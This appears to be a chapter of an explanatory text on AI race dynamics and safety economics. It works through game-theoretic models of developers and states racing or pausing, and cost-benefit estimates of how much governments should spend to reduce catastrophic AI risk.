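Developers also disagree about how dangerous a given system is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such disagreement leads to too much risk even among people who care only about the common good. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, whether it is taken depends on whoever judges it most favourably. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner released some, thinking that a few would do little harm, and they spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland.

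Suppose several developers could release a certain kind of system, and releasing it now would do the world $1 trillion of net harm. Each developer makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 trillion. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, or 29% for two developers, 50% for four and 82% for ten.

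None of these developers is selfish. If each also expected $500 billion in profit and added that to its estimate of the common good, the chance for four developers would rise from 50% to 77%. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, but developers who read the same research and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may behave more like three or four independent ones.

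An actor that knows about the curse can correct for it by acting only when its estimate is well above zero. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, where the true value of the step is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold in the units above is about $540 billion for two actors and $1 trillion for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational altruists will partly make this correction on their own, but would do far better with a majority vote. Competition works against both remedies. A developer that sets a high threshold loses customers to one that doesn't, and a company has no selfish reason to let its rivals vote on its products. Once the least worried developer releases its system, the others may see little point in waiting, because the harm will happen anyway.

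### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push firms toward safety. Airlines and carmakers would lose customers to their rivals if their products kept failing. Tsoy shows how this can work for companies that build products on someone else's language model. Suppose two travel agencies use chatbots, sell very similar trips and each make a profit of $30 million. One makes its chatbot safer, which saves enough in complaints and compensation to cut its costs by a fifth. In Tsoy's model of competition, its profit rises to about $56 million, while the other agency's falls to about $21 million.

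The first agency would therefore pay up to $26 million for the safer chatbot, although the two agencies together gain only $17 million. The other $9 million comes from customers it takes from its rival. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The desire to take business from a rival, which makes developers cut safety in a race, here makes them invest more in it.

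The agencies pay for their own accidents, and extra safety training never delays their chatbots or makes them less useful. Tsoy applies the result to errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition is likely to favour safety in frontier AI under the same conditions. Customers will move to the coding assistant that deletes the fewest files by mistake, but a developer that skips tests for biological-weapon risks gains time and loses no customers.

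A firm loses little ground by making its model safer if it can do the work while it trains the next model, or by hiring people it would not have used for capabilities research. Similarly, in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, when capability matters enough relative to skimping on safety (a large μ) and no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, the teams choose complete safety however much they dislike losing.

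Competition may change what firms spend their safety budgets on as well as how much they spend. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, 60 who make its products more reliable and 40 who study rare disasters that would hurt everyone. If a rival's assistant becomes more dependable, the developer can respond fastest by hiring 20 more reliability researchers and moving 20 of the disaster researchers to reliability work. Its safety staff grows to 120, but the number studying disasters falls from 40 to 20.

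## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

In the table of two developers, a penalty of 5 for going at full speed made both careful. A disaster that ruined the whole industry looks like a far larger penalty, but unlike a fine, it would also fall on a developer that had been careful. Fear of it is a reason to hold back only if holding back makes the disaster less likely, and that depends on what the rival does next.

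Theorists have modelled whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains rivals, and they disagree. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that two firms that care only about profit can hold each other to a safe pace if the danger is high enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in the interest of two rival states. The theorists disagree mainly about how a rival will respond when one side holds back.

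### A rival that will deploy anyway

Tan's two players are both almost able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], regardless of D.

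Suppose deployment costs $200 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion. Each player then wants to be first if the system is worth more than $250 billion. If it is worth $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $1.4 trillion and the follower $2 trillion. If a disaster would instead cost each player $100 trillion, the leader expects to lose $19.4 trillion and the follower $20 trillion. Leading is better by $600 billion in both cases.

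A player that compared deploying with a world in which nobody deployed would wait until the system was worth $2.75 trillion. Between $250 billion and $2.75 trillion, players rush to deploy systems on which they expect to lose money, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". With the $100 trillion disaster, the top of that range rises to about $25 trillion. A greater danger therefore does not change the speed of the race, but it lowers the winner's expected return.

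The pressure grows if a player thinks it is the safer of the two. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With the $10 trillion disaster, it expects to lose $3 trillion by following, but only $2.2 trillion by deploying a system with no economic value. It would therefore deploy such a system just to keep its rival from going first, and the worse the disaster, the more it gains by doing so. Tan finds similar reasoning in the statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building AI by pointing to what less careful or less democratic rivals would do.

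Under nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike, and could retaliate against one, can expect to remain at peace. It is choosing between war and peace, so a more destructive war deters it more. In Tan's race, by contrast, a player that refrains still faces its rival's AGI, with the same risk of disaster.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever the player does. Suppose instead that the rival would hold back too with probability q, leaving both players where they started. With the $1 trillion system and the $10 trillion disaster, waiting would cost a player (1 − q) × $2 trillion on average. When q is above 30%, that is less than the leader's expected loss of $1.4 trillion. With the $100 trillion disaster, q need only be above 3%. The catastrophe cancels out only for a player that is certain its restraint will change nothing. For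 any other player, a larger catastrophe makes restraint more attractive, because a smaller chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify it.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is, would not slow the race, since it would only raise the players' estimates of D. But if it also convinced each player that the other was now afraid, it would raise q, and a small rise in q might be enough to slow the race.

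Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. If the follower received 40% of the value, a player would not want to lead until the system was worth $1.25 trillion, five times the earlier threshold, and with an equal split nobody would want to lead at all. In today's market, several developers sell competing models, so coming second is clearly worth something. But Tan's assumption is about an AGI that would let its owner dominate the other side economically and militarily. Roussel and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged the idea that winning would bring such a decisive advantage.

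### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed.

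There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a constant or rising chance per unit of time (the hazard) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps the frontier at the threshold.

A firm's profit at any moment is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is greater than β, profits grow when the firms advance together, at a rate proportional to α − β. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

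Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, but they also face the hazard. Both are therefore better off racing if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Neither could then be trusted to pace, since by racing, a firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does.

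Above that level, both firms would rather pace together. Neither can achieve this alone, because if only one slows down, the frontier and the danger advance just as before. But a firm that is slightly ahead has more influence. If it slows to the safe pace for a moment while its rival catches up, both avoid the hazard for that moment, and the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This is worth doing when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, even against a rival that always races. A threat to race whatever happens is then not credible, because a firm would slow down as soon as it was ahead.

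Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem puts these comparisons together. It covers equilibria in which firms look only at the current state of capabilities and safety:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

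If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further past safety, they replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, times a firm's starting profit per unit of time, and racing together is worth 1/(2 + hazard) times that profit. If one unit of time is 30 years, the discount rate is 10% a year and the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3% a year.

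| Hazard | Chance of disaster per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 1% a year, the firms race, and the chance of a disaster within 30 years is 26%. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected toll in the first year alone is about 80 million people. These deaths don't affect the firms' decision or the cutoffs, because a disaster costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the loss to society.

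Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is a hazard of about 1.1% a year, and the firms in the example race at that level. A 25% chance is a hazard of about 2.9% a year, and at that level they could end up racing or pacing. The same selfish firms might therefore behave quite differently depending on which end of his range they believed.

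In the example, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by only 6.7% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 3.3%. If the rivalry were much fiercer, with figures of 60% and 55%, the cutoffs would be 2.5% and 30% a year. The lower cutoff would hardly move because it depends on what the firms gain by advancing together, which would still be small. The upper one would rise ninefold because it depends on what a firm gains from its own progress. Fierce rivalry therefore greatly widens the range in which the firms would all prefer to pace but may race because they don't trust each other.

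Faster safety research narrows that range and moves it down. With g = 0.9 in the original example, the cutoffs fall to about 0.3% and 0.7% a year, because firms that keep pace with safety give up little growth. A government or charity that funded safety research would therefore make systems safer and could also persuade selfish firms to pace without regulating them.

But pacing also depends on where the firms start. In this model, systems that are already too powerful stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. In the example with a 3% hazard, two equally advanced firms that expect each other to cooperate will pause for up to about 3.7 years. If safety research needs longer than that, they race on, because they would lose too much by waiting and would be in danger the whole time. Selfish firms that would both stop at the safety threshold may therefore still refuse to pause once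 they are well past it.

### What rivals can see

Pacing works in this model because a firm that speeds up gains no lead, since its rival sees what it is doing and matches it at once. Real developers use their newest AI models internally before releasing them, and rivals may know little about them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building an AI model and deploying it. The AI model starts to earn profits, create risk and be visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

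A firm that secretly races throughout a lag of length L is (1 − g)L ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The firm that cheated keeps its higher profits until disaster strikes. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough, unless the hazard is above (1 − g)α, in which case pacing can survive any lag.

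In the example with the 10% discount rate, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 2.6 years if the hazard is 2% a year, and up to about 18 years if it is 3%. Secrecy is a bigger problem under the fiercer rivalry described above, where the lag must be under three months at a 3% hazard and under about 13 months at 5%. At 3%, a developer that kept a new model secret for half a year could end the cooperation, even if it did not want a disaster.

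Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A selfish firm would accept such an inspector if its rival did too, because inspection lets both slow down safely.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, where a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival were not advancing, because a firm that stops there knows the other will do the same. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and racing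 until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

They then allow for the possibility that the rival is a type that will never stop. Tan's rival is certain to be this type. How much a firm can doubt its rival and still stop depends on the danger and on how fast news travels. If the discount rate is 10% a year, disaster in their main example comes after about a year of further development on average, and news takes an average of two years to arrive. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster if each firm gives its rival less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, the firms can either stop together on an agreed date or race to disaster. Above 17%, a firm does better by stopping first and waiting for its rival to notice.

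These figures are low because the hazard is extreme, and the firms would need more trust if the danger were milder. In this example, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. If each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, they can stop together when this news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement collapses, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will follow quickly.

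This seems to conflict with the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which disaster was least likely when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability. But teams in that model choose their safety levels only once. Knowing how strong a rival is makes that single gamble more tempting, and nobody can respond to a rival's cut before the race is over. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms see what their rivals do in time to react, so a firm that speeds up provokes a response and gains less.

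Near the end of a long race, rivals can be left with one last chance to win. Tan expects good monitoring to calm the early stages, since a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work. But a lagging player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own, because it will have no later chance to catch up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face this situation, since their profits continue as long as no disaster happens and no level of capability wins the game. If AGI will give its first owner lasting control, restraint should therefore matter most, and be hardest, just before deployment.

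### Two states and a moratorium

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, which means taking every precaution. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both, and if a state that paused wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is C, which can be much greater than 1. The parameter σ measures how far the outcome depends on luck and unknowns rather than on which state is more capable.

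Suppose the states are equally capable, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C is greater than about 1.6, so above that value the best response to a pause is to pause. If the other state races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, so it is the best response only if C is greater than about 8.9.

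Between those values, both pausing and both racing are stable, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust. Below 1.6 is Preemption, in which both race, and above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, in which both pause. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a world they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the other races in the hope of overtaking it. Their formulas give these ranges of C:

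| Leading state's chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption (both race) | Trust (both race or both pause) | Subversion (only the weaker races) | Safe Harmony (both pause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the last row, the weaker state would win only 12% of the time if both paused, but 38% if it alone raced. The leading state already wins so often that it would rather protect its victory from disaster. A large lead therefore makes the leader more careful and its rival more reckless, so a moratorium depends on convincing the weaker state, which has less to lose by racing.

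Two changes favour a moratorium. If losing is less bad, with W = 0.7, equal states can sustain a pause once C exceeds 0.8 and will pause even without trust once C exceeds 5.9. If the outcome depends more on luck, with σ = 0.2 and W back at 1, racing does less to ensure victory, so the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for extinction is around 5% but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In their model, the precautions that a state skips determine both how dangerous its system is and how much faster it moves, so a higher risk makes it easier for states to keep a mutual pause but harder for one of them to pause alone. For equal states, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 2.9 to 0.6 and raises the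 threshold for pausing alone from 5.2 to 21.

In this model, fear can stop even a state whose rival is racing, which Tan's model rules out, because a state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and the world is safe when it does. That is hard to square with a real moratorium, since a country that has stopped developing superintelligence can hardly be the first to build it. If a paused state never wins against a racing rival, it expects −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing. The catastrophe cancels out, as in Tan's model, so no value of C would make the state stop alone. But if both states have paused, each still has a reason to keep its word if C is greater than about 2.3. A state that broke the pause and won for certain would then expect 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than the 0.5 it expects if both keep the pause.

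The two models agree once restraint means the same thing in both. Fear of catastrophe cannot make a state stop alone if its rival will go ahead regardless, but it can keep two states from breaking a pause that both already observe, as long as catastrophe is bad enough compared with winning.

Restraint depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit that year, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to link their AI safety institutes. This evidence supports their claim, but it doesn't show how large C is. C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so it may fall if leaders become more afraid of AI but also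 more excited about its military and economic promise. Neither the declaration nor the agreement required a government to give up a lead.

### Which game the race is

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular argument for racing to build AI, which is that if we don't build it, they will. People who argue this way often concede that everyone would be better off if nobody built it, so the situation they describe is a prisoner's dilemma.

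*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from the prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan's summary, this becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the report describes the moment before the race begins, when the players can still choose whether to take part, while the real race is already under way. But a race can still be slowed after it starts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are already racing and can change speed at any moment. Tan's objection holds only if it is too late for a rival to see the players slow down and follow.

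The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the same assumptions that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a coordination game. The argument is strongest for war, because a state that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack before that happens. This danger falls on the leader in particular, so unlike the risk of a shared accident, it counts against taking the lead.

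The danger may also build up over time. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. A state that expects each further year of racing to add to the danger gains something from every year of restraint, even if it doubts the restraint will last.

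In a coordination game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player would stop if it were sure that its rivals would. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that as well.

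Both men described the preferences of players in a coordination game. Their answers are weak evidence, because nobody could test them and a firm that meant to cheat would say the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. Without enforcement, selfish firms in a prisoner's dilemma would break their promises to slow down. In a coordination game, each firm would need only to see that the others had slowed, and to see it soon enough to speed up again if they had not.

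## What states would pay for the sake of their own living citizens

Even a state with no rivals has to decide how much to spend on safety, and it has far more to lose than any firm. The firm in the earlier example, worth $1 trillion, spent $3.2 billion on safety and left a 0.2% chance of disaster. Suppose the disaster would kill everyone, and the American government values the lives of its 330 million citizens at $7 million each. Its loss would be $2,310 trillion. Under the same formula, it would spend $18.7 billion and leave a risk of about one in 1.2 million. If it valued all 8 billion people's lives at the same rate, it would spend $25.1 billion and leave a risk of one in 28 million. A government that cared only about Americans would therefore leave 24 times as much risk as the social optimum, but thousands of times less than the firm.

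Under that formula, safety is cheap because every $1.4 billion spent halves the danger. Researchers who assume safety costs much more still conclude that governments should spend far more on it than they do.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

American agencies already put a price on lives when they write rules for cars and power stations. They base it on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If people want $700 on average to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together want $7 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

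Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

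They then propose a package of measures to reduce the danger:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against pandemics | $176.4 billion |
| A network that looks for new germs in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Steps to make nuclear war less likely | Up to $10 billion |
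| Research on AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit to Americans as follows:

- A catastrophe that killed 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
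- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays at the start of the decade and the benefit arrives only at the end, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley used the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. The package is therefore worth its cost on purely self-interested grounds, without giving any weight to foreigners or future generations.

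The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a large set of possible worlds that match the evidence about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is likelier, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But these estimates are judgements, and the conservative one leaves limited room for error. If the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, it would be worth $323 billion to Americans, less than its $400 billion cost.

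The calculation for the whole package is also weak evidence about AI, which receives about 3% of the money. By the same test, spending $10 billion on AI research alone would be worthwhile for living Americans if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 52,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the research would need to remove about one part in 540 of that risk. This is easier to believe than the claim about the package. But someone who thought the whole risk was one in 100,000 could not justify the research by the lives it might save in such a catastrophe.

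### A share of national income

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount. The pandemic response is also imperfect evidence of what people would pay for public goods. People who stayed at home protected themselves as well as others, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets no more protection than someone who doesn't.

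His second argument uses the value of life directly. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the sum over that period is equivalent to 5–10% of income each year.

But willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't settle how much to spend, because money may buy little safety. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption now and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. The person spends until another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it could buy. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

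s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's future life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. Their product is 0.018, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

These three numbers depend on each other, since more spending lowers the remaining risk, so Jones also solves a full version of the model that accounts for this. In his main case, the danger arrives after ten years and has a 1% chance of causing extinction if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk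 or the value of life lowers the best share to 8.3%. If the danger is 20 years away, the best share is 10.2% a year, because people have longer to pay.

How well spending works matters at least as much. Solving Jones's equation with different assumptions about it gives these results:

| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best spending per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
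| 10% | Nothing | 1% |
| 20% | 7% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% | 16% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 99% | 7% of GDP | 0.52% |

A self-interested country spends most when safety work is moderately effective. It spends less when the work is very effective, because a smaller sum is enough, and nothing when the work is so ineffective that even the first dollar would be wasted. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33%. In a later draft, Jones wrote that spending 1% of GDP "can be justified" in most cases, where he had earlier called it optimal.

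Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much safety money can buy. They estimate that their $400 billion package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, whereas in Jones's main case the same reduction would cost about 3% of American GDP a year for ten years, or $9 trillion. Their package includes defences against pandemics and nuclear war, which may be easier to improve than the safety of AI systems that nobody has built yet. Still, both calculations support spending much more, and a government unsure which is more accurate can begin by funding research to test whether safety work succeeds.

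### When several countries share the bill

The calculations so far assume that the people who pay for safety are also the ones who benefit. But a safer AI system protects everyone, so each government would like others to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not buy it alone, though a coalition that split the cost would gain.

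Such a coalition can be hard to hold together. Suppose the United States has four allies that each value the measure at $200 billion, so that the five countries together value it at $1,446 billion. All of them gain if they share the cost in proportion to their benefit, with each ally paying about $138 billion. If one ally leaves, it saves its $138 billion, and the others will still buy the measure because they value it at $1,246 billion. A second ally can also leave, because the remaining three countries value the measure at $1,046 billion. If a third leaves, the remaining two value the measure at less than it costs, and nobody buys it. Each ally therefore wants to be one of the two that leave, and the measure may fail even though all five countries want it.

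Jones's 15.8% falls in the same way if the people in his model live in several equally large countries, and each country chooses its spending to protect only its own citizens, taking the others' spending as given. His equation implies that two countries would each spend 8.3% of GDP, four would each spend 0.6%, and five or more would spend nothing. Every citizen would still be willing to pay 15.8% if everyone else did too. Treaties are the usual remedy, and governments have decades of experience with them from climate policy.

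The problem is smaller for measures that cost little compared with the benefit to a single country. The United States would gain from $10 billion of AI safety research even if no other country contributed, provided the research was as effective as the earlier test required. A government that spends nothing even on this research does so for other reasons.

### Why governments spend so little

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation had a $20 million grant programme for AI safety, about six cents per American. Shulman and Thornley call it a promising step, but their own proposal for AI would cost up to $1 billion a year, or $3 per American. Jones finds it worthwhile to spend 1% of GDP, about $280 billion or $850 per American, in most of his simulations. Governments also fund other safety work, including public institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere that study and test advanced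 models. Yet even if American public spending on AI safety were fifty times the size of those grants, it would only match Shulman and Thornley's proposal, and would be 1/280 of Jones's figure.

The need to win elections may explain why governments don't spend $3 per person, a sum too small for cost to be the reason. If the full package works as Shulman and Thornley assume, then in 999 cases out of 1,000 voters will see no difference between a president who paid for it and one who didn't. Taxpayers pay at once, while much of the protection comes after the president has left office. A leader who prevents a catastrophe may also get no credit, because voters can't tell that it would have happened. Bostrom notes a similar danger for campaigners. If their call for a pause is ignored and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning.

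The benefits are also spread thinly. On the conservative figures, the package gives each American a benefit of about $1,960 for a cost of about $1,210, a net gain of $75 a year over the decade. That is too little to make most people join a campaign or change their vote. People who didn't campaign would also share the gain, so citizens free-ride on each other much as countries do. A company that would lose billions of dollars from a delay has a much stronger reason to lobby.

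Officials may also doubt that the risk is real. No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. Surveys of researchers are a poor substitute. Shulman and Thornley report that small changes in the wording of one survey's questions changed the answers implausibly. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at one in 10,000, rather than one in 100, would need to believe that $10 billion of research could remove about a fifth of that risk for the spending to make sense.

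Governments also neglect dangers that nobody disputes, so doubt is probably not the whole explanation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which would make it worth $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a chance of about 1% a year, so a cut that size would prevent one in five. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to reduce the risk by more than that for less money, yet they judge that the country seriously underspends on such measures. Short political horizons and thinly spread benefits would hold back AI safety spending even if every official accepted Ord's estimate.

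### People who will die anyway

A government that wants its living citizens to survive may also have a reason to hurry. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with heart disease, who will die without it. He arrived at the 97% acceptable risk in the first section by comparing 40 years of remaining life with 1,400 and assuming that the only alternative was never to launch.

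His next model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only while a tenth of that risk outweighs the loss of the 2.5% who die before they can benefit. The two balance when the risk is about 19%. At that point a person who cares only about life expectancy should want the launch to go ahead. Bostrom's equations give these best delays:

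| Part of the risk that safety work removes each year | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if it starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

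The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace, because slow work makes delay pointless and very fast work makes a long delay unnecessary.

These results need not contradict Jones, because he asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway, while Bostrom asks when it should come. Bostrom's citizens would also pay a great deal for faster safety research. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching at the best time gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, they would wait about two years longer and could expect about 1,270 years. The gain of 150 years is almost four times what they have left today.

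How much risk people would accept depends heavily on how much they value the distant future. A government that used the 3% discount rate common in American policy would count the 1,400 years as worth about 33 and the 40 years as worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 97% to about 44%. At the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley use, it would be about 26%. In Bostrom's tables, discounting pushes the launch later, though it can instead favor an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

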